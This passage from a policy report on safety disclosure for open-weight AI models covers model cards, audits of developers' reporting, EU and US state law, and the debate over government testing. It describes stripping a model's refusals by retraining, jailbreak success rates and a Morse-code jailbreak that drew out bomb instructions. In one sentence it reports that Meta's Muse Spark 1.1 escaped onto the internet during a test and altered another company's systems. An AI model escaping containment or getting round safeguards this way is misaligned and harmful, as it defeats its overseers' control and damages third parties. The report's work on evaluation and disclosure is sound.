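The card also has fields for how the model responds to five kinds of harmful request: direct ones, reworded ones, role-play, requests that escalate over several turns, and jailbreaks. The developer gives the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or another model judged the answers. Other fields cover how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards, known failures, and what the developer did not test. The card ends with a notice that the results apply only to this version and that anyone who fine-tunes the model has to test it again.

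Chae and colleagues consider the objection that disclosure rules often fail. Research has found that nutrition labels and privacy notices inform few consumers and impose costs on everyone. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of model cards are technically capable companies. This answer is reasonable for a software firm but less so for a hospital. The card is also several pages long.

A more serious weakness is that the card makes safety benchmark scores optional, because Chae and colleagues treat a model's origins as more important. The card also has no field for what the model could do in biology or hacking once its refusals are removed, or for what test result would have stopped the release. It is mainly useful to deployers. Even if a developer fills in every field conscientiously, outsiders may still be unable to judge whether it should have published the weights.

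### A combined list

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, argue that existing evaluation practices largely suit closed models and miss risks specific to open weights. No one proposal covers everything that the releases so far have shown to matter. Combining them, and adding what was missing in those releases, gives a list of eight disclosures:

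1. Tests: the harms the developer looked for, the number of questions or tasks, and any serious harm it left out.
2. Version: whether each test used the published weights, a filtered service or an altered copy, with a measured refusal rate for the copy.
3. Testers: who they were, who paid them, and whether they needed the developer's approval to publish.
4. Effort: the tools, the number of attempts, and the type and cost of any retraining.
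5. Results: the scores, next to those of human experts and of existing open-weight models that received the same treatment.
6. Release threshold: the result that would have stopped the release, and whether the developer chose it before seeing the scores.
7. Moderation: which safeguards are in the weights, which exist only on the developer's service, and which the developer left out.
8. Deployers' tasks: the protections that a company has to add before it offers the model to the public.

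Moderation includes filtering the training data. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing the filtering used. Those omissions make it hard to work out why filtering protected the small models in the *Deep Ignorance* study but did little for gpt-oss.

Even careful developers tend not to fully disclose their threshold for releasing a model. OpenAI reported that its internal Safety Advisory Group had judged the gpt-oss results, but outsiders can't check that judgment without the company's criteria for a "High" rating.

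Some results could help an attacker, so developers may have good reason to keep them private. In such cases, Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers should, at a minimum, state publicly whether the model crossed each threshold and give the methods and full results to a government body such as an AI safety institute.

### One release, documented well and badly

Suppose a company publishes the weights of Heron, an invented model with 30 billion parameters. The table shows two ways the company could fill in the list.

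| Disclosure | Adequate entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 600 harmful requests; 300 harmless requests that sound alarming; 120 questions on faulty biology experiments; 50 hacking challenges. No tests in chemistry or in languages other than English. | "Heron underwent extensive safety testing." |
| Version | Refusals: the published weights, without a filter or system prompt. Capabilities: a copy retrained to comply, which refused 3 of the 600 harmful requests. | "All tests took place before release." |
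| Testers | Company staff. A named university group repeated the biology test for a fixed fee and can publish without the company's approval. | "Internal and external experts." |
| Effort | $30,000 of computing to retrain the copy; web search and coding tools; ten attempts at each hacking challenge. No extra training in biology or hacking. | "State-of-the-art methods." |
| Results | Published weights: refused 94% of harmful requests, 71% of the same requests with known jailbreaks, and 5% of harmless ones. Altered copy: 36 biology questions right (experts 62, best existing open model 33) and 9 challenges solved (best existing open model 11). The existing models had the same retraining. | "Heron showed no significant uplift." |
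| Release threshold | Set before testing: no release if the altered copy answers 50 biology questions or solves 20 challenges. | "Risks were within acceptable limits." |
| Moderation | Refusal training in the weights. The filter on the company's website is not in the download. | "Safety is built in." |
| Deployers' tasks | Add a filter for prompts and answers before public use. Repeat the refusal tests after any fine-tuning. | "Please use Heron responsibly." |

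A company that wants to build a chatbot on Heron can see from the adequate entries that known jailbreaks get past the model's refusals 29% of the time, and that the company has to supply its own filter. Someone worried about marginal risk can see that the altered copy did slightly better than existing models in biology and slightly worse in hacking, though the biology lead was three questions out of 120 and could easily be due to chance.

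The adequate column also lets critics argue from the same figures as the company. The company did not train its copy further in biology, as a determined attacker might. On a similar test, gpt-oss scored about 6 percentage points higher with that extra training and a browser than with only its refusals removed. The same gain would take Heron's copy from 36 correct answers to about 43, still below the limit of 50. A critic might reply that attackers will have better methods in two years, or that 50 is too high a limit when experts score 62.

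Every statement in the empty column could be true of the same release and the same tests. Real developers have published similar statements. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's public account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 was one sentence, which said the company had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". They couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards.

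An adequate entry can also be very short. A developer that ran no capability tests can write "none", so users know not to rely on any. Mistral's one-sentence note about Mistral 7B Instruct would have been an adequate entry under "moderation" if Mistral had included it with the weights.

### What developers reported in 2025

Bowen and colleagues reviewed the safety reporting of six companies in early 2025, mostly for one recent model or model family each. OpenAI came closest to their proposal, with detailed results for o1 both before and after safeguards. Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards, and Anthropic only on versions of Claude with few refusals. The other three, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, released open weights, and none reported both sets of results. Meta gave one sentence, Alibaba showed that Qwen-2 seldom complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography or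 privacy, and DeepSeek's model card for V3 had no safety evaluation.

This was an informal reading of a few reports, without a scoring scheme, and it predates most of the relevant releases, including gpt-oss and Inkling.

In a more systematic review, Casper and colleagues looked at organisations that had released a general-purpose language model in 2025 and selected the ten with the most Hugging Face downloads as of 15 October. They read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most downloaded model, and did the same for a group of image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. For each model, they recorded whether the documents mentioned each of five kinds of safeguard that matter particularly for open weights.

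| Safeguard | Language models mentioning it (of 10) | Image and video models mentioning it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing altered copies of the model | 1 | 0 |
| Technical methods of staged release | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace or identify copies | 0 | 0 |

Only gpt-oss had tests of altered copies. The figure for data selection is less encouraging than it looks because a mention could be as short as one sentence, as it may have been for Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Some longer accounts covered the data for later safety training but included little about removing dangerous material from the original training data, which seems to be the hardest kind of filtering to undo.

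Casper and colleagues warn that their table is not a scorecard and that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. They offer three possible explanations for the blanks: developers don't use these safeguards, they use them without saying so, or good methods don't exist yet. The third explanation probably accounts for many of the blanks on tamper resistance, given how quickly outside teams defeat the current methods. It can't account for the blanks on testing altered copies, because OpenAI had shown that such tests were possible, though a smaller developer might not have the resources for the same effort.

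The table leaves out much ordinary safety work. Developers got no credit for publishing refusal rates or for testing the unaltered model's knowledge of weapons. They also got no credit for releasing a separate filter, as Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA had. The staged release row covers technical arrangements, such as running part of a model on the developer's server, but not simple beta testing. The ten organisations do not include Meta or Mistral.

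A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025) compared companies on whether their released weights included safeguards that resist tampering. It found none in Meta's released models, xAI's Grok 1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The comparison agrees with the table but adds little independent evidence, because the institute relied largely on the companies' own pages.

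### Five hundred model cards

Chae and colleagues looked at many more models in much less detail. They collected the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and searched it for safety-related words. They found model cards for 498 models, safety-specific content for 376 and an acceptable use policy for 106.

The figure of 376, or 75.2%, seems high compared with the other audits' figures, probably because of the word lists. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes every word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that advertises a model's "multilingual capabilities" would count towards the 256 models that mention such risks. The list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". Because the search only matches words, a card can count even if the developer ran no tests. Chae and colleagues complain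 that many safety sections contain only general warnings, with no account of what the developer tested or how the model failed.

The survey is better evidence on how documentation varies. Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between how often a model was downloaded and how many safety words its documentation contained. Meta and Google generally used more of these words than Alibaba did for Qwen, whatever the model's popularity. So users apparently have not pushed developers to document the most widely used models better, and developers' own habits seem to matter more.

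The survey counts models rather than companies, so a single developer's disclosure habits can affect the totals. Qwen models make up 96 of the 500. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards and licences don't refer to it, so Chae and colleagues didn't count it. If Alibaba had linked to the policy from each card, the number of models with a policy would have risen from 106 to as many as 202.

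A link to the policy would at least make users aware of it, but the policy might not bind them. About 61% of the 500 models have permissive licences such as Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues argue that these licences leave no legal room for a separate list of forbidden uses. They add that US courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website only links to. The Apertus gate makes users accept the policy before they download, so they have notice of it, but the policy still conflicts with the Apache licence.

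### One family in 37

RAND published the most demanding audit in May 2026. Paskov and colleagues reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026, and compared these practices with four approaches they recommend for open weights (PE1 to PE4). One family met all four, and most met none.

This audit is stricter than a search for safety words, and it covers more developers than the ten in the earlier table. The two audits aren't fully independent, because Stephen Casper is an author of both. Paskov and colleagues also proposed their approaches in the same publication as the audit, after the models had come out, so the developers couldn't have followed that standard. The count is therefore better read as a description of normal practice than as a list of broken promises. Some developers had made more general promises, as DeepSeek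 did when it signed the Chinese safety commitments in December 2024.

Counting families gives a little-used model the same weight as one with millions of downloads, so the count doesn't show what share of the models people run came with adequate tests.

None of these audits includes Inkling, which came out in July 2026. A repeat of Casper and colleagues' survey that covered the releases of late 2026 would probably list Inkling and Apertus 1.5 with gpt-oss, as models whose developers reported testing altered copies. The two new entries would be less detailed than OpenAI's, because neither developer published detailed results from those tests.

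An audit of published documents also can't detect a test whose results a developer kept private. DeepSeek reportedly ran internal evaluations of severe risks in 2025, but in an audit it would look the same as a company that had run none. Interviews with developers might uncover some of these tests, but outsiders would have to take the developer's word for the results. It would be simpler for developers to list the tests they did not run, and the safety card already has a field for this. An auditor could then count tests that developers say they did not run separately from fields left blank.

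## What the law requires open-weight developers to disclose

Most developers publish little of what these proposals ask for, and few break any law by omitting it. The European Union's AI Act covers the most developers, but nearly all the safety testing information it requires goes to regulators, not the public. Three US states require companies to publish safety results, but only if they have high revenue and train very large models.

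### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the language models described so far. A company cannot avoid them by giving its model away. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a free release counts as placing a model on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for older models. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires providers to:

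1. keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request;
2. give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the content they used for training.

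Article 53 requires developers to publish only the training summary, so even the developer of a closed model can comply without publishing any safety results.

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, does not appear to have changed these terms.

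The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss and DeepSeek used for R1, should meet the licence condition, but licences that limit commercial use probably don't. Commission guidelines from July 2025 rule out licences that allow only research, or that require users above a certain size to get separate permission, as Llama 2's did. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open and Mistral's for Large 4 also reserve some commercial uses. The exemption is not meant for models that developers sell, but uploading a model to an open repository does not in itself count as making money from it, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

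The exemption is based on the premise that an openly released model is already transparent. That is partly true because anyone can test the weights, but the weights don't show which tests the developer ran or what it found, as outsiders discovered with GLM-5.2. The Act's recitals make a similar point about training data, which is why open-source developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The same reasoning seems to support a duty to document safety tests.

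### When a model poses systemic risk

The exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must then meet all four duties and some further ones. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the further duties as evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing; assessing and reducing systemic risks; reporting serious incidents; and protecting the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties apply to open-source models too.

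The recitals explain that being transparent and openly licensed is not a good enough reason to excuse such a model.

Someone who modifies an open-weight model can also become its provider under the Act. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, the Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. The Commission adjusts this limit if the original posed systemic risk. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing, so someone who uploads a copy without safeguards would normally not have to meet a provider's documentation requirements.

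### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that don't sign it have to show compliance by other means. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Signatories send the AI Office two main documents. One is a framework that describes how the company assesses systemic risk and decides whether it is acceptable. The other is a report on each model, covering the evaluations and their results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for going ahead. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. Signatories also report serious incidents to the office.

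The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish summaries of the two documents, without sensitive details, only if and as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company is the first to judge what is necessary. The AI Office might therefore learn exactly what test result would stop a release, which METR could not get from OpenAI. A hospital choosing a model would learn this only if the company included it in a summary.

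According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code recognises that developers struggle to monitor open-weight models after release. The Code places more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warning the companies that build on a model about its risks.

### California, New York and Illinois

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and amendments to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template.

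All three apply to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the safety duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

None of the laws has an exception for open weights. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model to include making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition. Publishing weights for download clearly fits it.

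A large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews its safeguards before deployment. It must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day of deployment. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as the report. Unlike the AI Act, these laws require a form of upfront disclosure.

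Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report, but it doesn't have to include safety results. It must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions. In California and New York, the civil penalties for failing to publish apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train one of the world's most capable models, publish its weights, and comply without disclosing whether it had tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

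The table shows the main differences between the three laws. The Illinois dates and penalties come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) confirms when New York's law takes effect.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
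| Framework due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The most promising addition is Illinois's annual audit, in which an auditor with no financial interest in the company checks whether it has complied with the disclosure rules and its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the law, and the company must then publish a redacted copy of the audit report. An auditor could discover, for example, that a company had ignored a threshold it had set. But the auditor doesn't test the model or assess whether the threshold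 was sensible.

Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

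### What counts as catastrophic

The state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a crime largely on its own, or escaped control. Large frontier developers don't have to report refusal rates or how a model answers a suicidal user.

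The definition also limits one version of the marginal risk argument. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can discount what is in a textbook but not what another company's open-weight model would also reveal. If the Kimi K3 weights already gave useful help with a weapon, a new model that gave the same help could still pose a catastrophic risk under this definition. This should make it harder for developers to justify each release by comparing it with the last one, though they only have to assess and report the risk. None of the three laws forbids a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights if the developer's own framework allows it.

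### How few models are covered

A common estimate is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters the model uses at each step. A model that uses 30 billion parameters would need about 556 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^26 operations. That is far more text than developers are known to use, so even a very large company can publish a model the size of Muse Glimmer without a transparency report.

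California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, considering the views of the open-source community. New York's new oversight office may consider requiring further publications. The thresholds and the contents of the reports could therefore change without a completely new law, although California's department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

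### The dispute over federal testing

The US federal government has no comparable disclosure law, but it tests some models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the order lets the government access certain models in the 30 days before release.

At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. People familiar with the plan said it covers closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the exclusion would hold "at least for now", and Xinhua reported that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities improved sharply.

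Supporters of open models had lobbied against restrictions. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that open-weight models help AI develop and make it more secure. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to support US open-source AI and that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. In December the Business Software Alliance asked Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits such as lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

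Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives a fuller argument for reviewing open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models altogether would be a terrible idea, but he thinks that whatever justifies testing a closed model also justifies testing an open one. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. He argues that it makes no sense to excuse version 1.2 from the same testing just because Meta planned to publish its weights.

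Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which affects what a government review should measure but gives little reason to skip the review. The government could test a copy without safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer to the objection that testing safeguards is pointless than MacCarthy's reply, which is that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them or training another model on their outputs. That reply is a little weak, because the operator of a closed model can detect abusive fine-tuning and stop it.

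Another objection is that the government couldn't do anything about a model that failed. The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that most people rely on hosting sites and cloud companies, which are subject to US law, and that a ban would make a dangerous model much less attractive to ordinary companies. He concedes that a ban would not stop offshore users without international cooperation, particularly with China.

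Peng's objection is strong against a ban after release but much weaker against testing beforehand. If a US company submits its model while the weights are still private, officials can raise a problem in time for the company to fix it. For foreign models, the government can sometimes test a hosted version first, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3 less than two weeks before the White House meeting. The case for including open-weight models therefore seems stronger than the case for leaving them out, though American developers could be at a disadvantage if only they join the programme.

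The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* takes a position in between. It proposes antitrust protection for leading AI companies when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported on 13 August that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in its AI testing framework after all. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, so it is hard to tell whether it includes them.

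Even if open-weight models were included, the public might not learn anything. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. Staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Users of open-weight models have lost a source of independent results, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

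### China

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. *Beyond the Binary* notes that they apply to both open and closed models but focus on matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights rather than on tests for dangerous capabilities.

The measures apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, including those that run a chatbot on someone else's open weights. A developer that only publishes weights appears to have few duties under the measures, although most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot or an API.

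China also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in September 2024 and revised a year later. It is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy sets conditions for publishing weights that go beyond the binding rules, but the company adopted it voluntarily.

### Two releases under the same laws

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented 30-billion-parameter model, earns $5 million a year and trained it on 10 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion operations, or 1.8 × 10^24. A company with $2 billion in revenue trained a second invented model, Osprey, on 80 trillion tokens. Osprey uses 300 billion parameters at each step, so its training took about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Both developers publish their weights on Hugging Face in March 2027, under Apache 2.0 and without a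 gate.

| Jurisdiction | Heron | Osprey |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. No duty to document safety tests. | The same, plus test documentation for the AI Office on request, information for companies that build on the model, and incident reports. Under the Code, a full safety report to the AI Office and possibly a public summary. |
| California and New York | Nothing | Publish a framework, and a summary of catastrophic risk assessments and results by the day of release. Report critical incidents to the state. |
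| Illinois | Nothing | Publish a transparency report by the day of release and report critical incidents. Framework and audit from 2028. |
| China | Little or nothing for the download alone. Content and user protection rules apply to anyone who offers the model as a public service. | The same |

Heron's developer could publish the badly written version of its model card, or no safety information, without breaking any of these disclosure rules. If the developer changed the licence to forbid commercial use, it would lose the EU exemption and have to document its tests for the AI Office, but it still wouldn't have to publish the results.

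Osprey's developer has to disclose more. The state laws require a summary of results but don't specify how detailed it must be. They also don't require the developer to state whether it tested the published weights or a copy with the refusals removed, or how much effort the testers put in. A statement such as "Osprey showed no significant uplift" might be enough, if it isn't misleading.

A model between these two sizes, such as one that uses 100 billion parameters at each step and is trained on 50 trillion tokens, would take about 3 × 10^25 operations to train. In the EU, the developer would have to test it for systemic risk and keep the results ready for the AI Office. In the three US states, the developer would not have to disclose anything to the public, even if the model were the most capable one available to download.

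## Arguments for and against disclosure at release

Where the law requires nothing, a developer about to publish weights still has to decide whether to test the model for safety, whether to publish the results, and whether to state which safeguards it built in or left out. These are separate decisions, though people often treat them as one, and developers have combined them in different ways. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for severe risks in 2025 and kept the results private. Mistral eventually stated that Mistral 7B Instruct had no moderation, without saying whether it had tested the model before release.

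All three decisions are also separate from whether to publish the weights at all. Greenblatt (*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, 2025) guesses that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. He still advises people who worry mainly about AI taking control from humans not to campaign against such releases, because open weights help outside safety research and make the public more aware of AI. But he thinks releasing such a model without evaluating it properly would be unacceptable, and he wants people to press companies not to mislead anyone about the dangers.

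### Why tell people at release

A company that builds on a downloaded model has to supply its own filters and monitoring, so it needs to know what protection the weights already provide. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) recommends that developers document a model's intended uses, its limits and the steps that reduce misuse. A sceptic could rightly reply that deployers should test their own products anyway, and that nobody can make them read the documentation. Even so, disclosure can save deployers from each having to rediscover the same fault. A developer could report in one sentence that known jailbreaks work on its model. If 500 companies each spent two weeks finding this out for themselves, they would use about 19 years of work in total.

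Zhang argues that because developers can't undo a release, everything they do beforehand matters more. A warning published a month after release reaches companies that have already built on the model.

This argument supports more than disclosure on the day of release. Results published with the weights help people decide whether to use the model, but they come too late for anyone outside the company to object to the release. Outsiders would need the results before then, as they had for Kimi K3. Same-day disclosure may still affect the developer's decision, since a company that knows it must publish an alarming score has a reason to fix the model first.

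Röttger complained that users couldn't tell whether Mistral had left moderation out of Mistral 7B on purpose. The model is equally unguarded either way, but knowing the reason would help users judge the developer. A company that left moderation out deliberately has presumably thought about what deployers will need to do, while one that overlooked it may have missed other problems too.

Disclosure also gives outsiders claims to check and compare. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations make this point in an opinion article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, noting that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss but presented no comparable evaluations. They write that those companies may also have judged their releases safe, but "we can only take their word for it". Özcan and colleagues also want a shared standard, because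 publishing evaluations alone would not fully solve the problem if each developer can choose the tests on which its model does well.

### Dangerous detail and unwanted attention

The most obvious objection to disclosure is that safety results could teach people how to do harm. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed test transcripts might reveal hazardous information. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on how to assess dangerous capabilities as of mutual interest, but considers methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities potentially too sensitive to share.

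This is a good reason to withhold detailed instructions for retraining a model, and OpenAI described its own method only in outline. It is a much weaker reason to withhold test scores, because knowing that a model answered 36 of 120 questions correctly doesn't teach anyone how to make a pathogen.

Researchers who study biological risks do publish such scores. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests what AI agents can do in biology, acknowledges that publishing such evaluations carries an "attention hazard", meaning it may draw attention to something dangerous. The researchers published anyway but left out the prompt for the Screening Evasion task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) likewise gives aggregate results without operational detail. It argues that concealing the evidence would hold back the development of training, governance and access controls.

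A developer might also fear that announcing weak safeguards will attract people looking for a model to abuse. Greenblatt acknowledges a related risk, that his own post could make AI-assisted bioterrorism more salient to potential terrorists. But people looking for an unguarded model would learn very little from a notice that one model lacks moderation, because such models are already easy to find. CBS News reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. Silence doesn't prevent publicity either, as Mistral found when 404 Media put Mistral 7B's answers in a headline.

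The fear is more reasonable if a notice would disclose a rare danger, such as a model being better than any other at planning a chemical attack. In that case, the developer should probably reconsider the release rather than the notice.

### The cost to small developers

Testing takes money and specialists. Partnership on AI describes red-teaming as resource-intensive and says it may still miss some kinds of misuse. A university group could not repeat OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss. Chae and colleagues also consider the concern that disclosure requirements slow innovation and reduce competition, presumably because large firms can more easily afford to comply.

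The usual answer is to require less of weaker models. Tse and colleagues recommend simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier. That seems right as long as the requirements depend on the model's ability rather than the company's size, because a small team can train a model that is mediocre in general but very good at biology.

Cost is a reason to do fewer tests, but it costs nothing to say which ones the developer skipped.

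Someone could also steal the safeguard-free copy of a model that a company makes for its tests, but Bowen and colleagues think strict security can deal with this risk. The theft matters less for an open-weight model, because anyone can make a similar copy once the weights are public. It would still matter if the stolen copy had extra training in dangerous skills.

### Models without a settled use

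A base model may be used in a tutoring program, a crime writer's software or a filter that has to recognise hate speech to block it. No single standard of moderation suits all of these. Mistral gives a similar reason for not tuning its models for safety.

This is a good argument against grading a base model on its refusals, but it isn't a reason for a developer to leave out the fact that the model has no refusal training. It also doesn't apply to tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model's knowledge of pathogens is the same whichever product a company builds on it.

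### False reassurance

A favourable report may persuade people that a model is safer than it is. *The Singapore Consensus* cites a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after its release.

Developers also have an incentive to choose flattering results to report. Chae and colleagues discuss "safetywashing", in which an organisation appears safe by reporting measurements that have little to do with actual safety. They argue that selective disclosure becomes harder if a developer's model card, usage policy and licence all have to agree, and that outside audits can help. Audits seem more useful than this consistency requirement, because a company can easily omit the same failure from all three documents.

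Most of this danger comes from vague reports, such as the empty entries for Heron. A refusal rate of 94% is harder to misread, at least for readers who work out that it means the model would answer about 60 of every 1,000 harmful requests.

### Rivals, governments and outside testers

A developer that publishes bad results may look worse than one that publishes nothing. Competitors can quote the figures, and officials can use them to justify restrictions. This may be a particular concern for Chinese companies, if Sarah Sun is right that regulators and investors in China are wary of models whose developers call them risky. They also face pressure from abroad. Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reports that in July 2026 the US government was considering how to respond to Moonshot's Kimi K3. Supporters of restrictions could have cited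 poor safety scores if Moonshot had published them.

Keeping a fault secret protects the developer less when the weights are public, because a rival or a government can run its own tests, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. But secrecy still delays discovery, and outsiders may never test for the fault the developer found. A developer that discloses voluntarily can therefore be at a disadvantage to those that don't. This is probably the most serious objection to voluntary disclosure, but it is also a reason to require disclosure from all developers.

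Some would argue that developers needn't publish anything because anyone can test open weights. But outside tests usually come after release and can't show what the developer tested. They also work better alongside disclosure. One benefit of openness that Tse and colleagues list is that outsiders can find discrepancies between a developer's claims and a model's behaviour. Outsiders can do this only if the developer has made claims.

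The table shows how far each objection applies to the three decisions.

| Objection | Testing the model | Publishing results | Stating moderation choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details may guide misuse | Only if the material leaks | Strong for methods and transcripts, weak for scores | No |
| Attracts abusers | No | Somewhat | Slightly |
| Burdens small developers | Yes | Slightly, once the tests are done | No |
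| A base model has no single use | For refusal tests only | For refusal scores only | No |
| Reassures falsely | Yes, it may mislead the developer itself | Yes | Only if the developer overstates its safeguards |
| Rivals and governments may exploit it | No, if the results stay private | Yes | Slightly |
| Anyone can test the weights | Partly | Partly | No, tests can't show what the developer intended |

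The objections give developers little reason to avoid stating their moderation choices. A statement such as "This model has no refusal training, so add your own filter before public use" takes a minute to write and contains nothing an attacker could use. The objections to publishing test results are stronger, but they mostly concern particular details that a developer can leave out.

### Summaries and thresholds

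Bowen and colleagues ask companies to state, at a minimum, whether the model crossed each capability threshold. This avoids revealing exact scores, but the answer then depends on where the company set the threshold.

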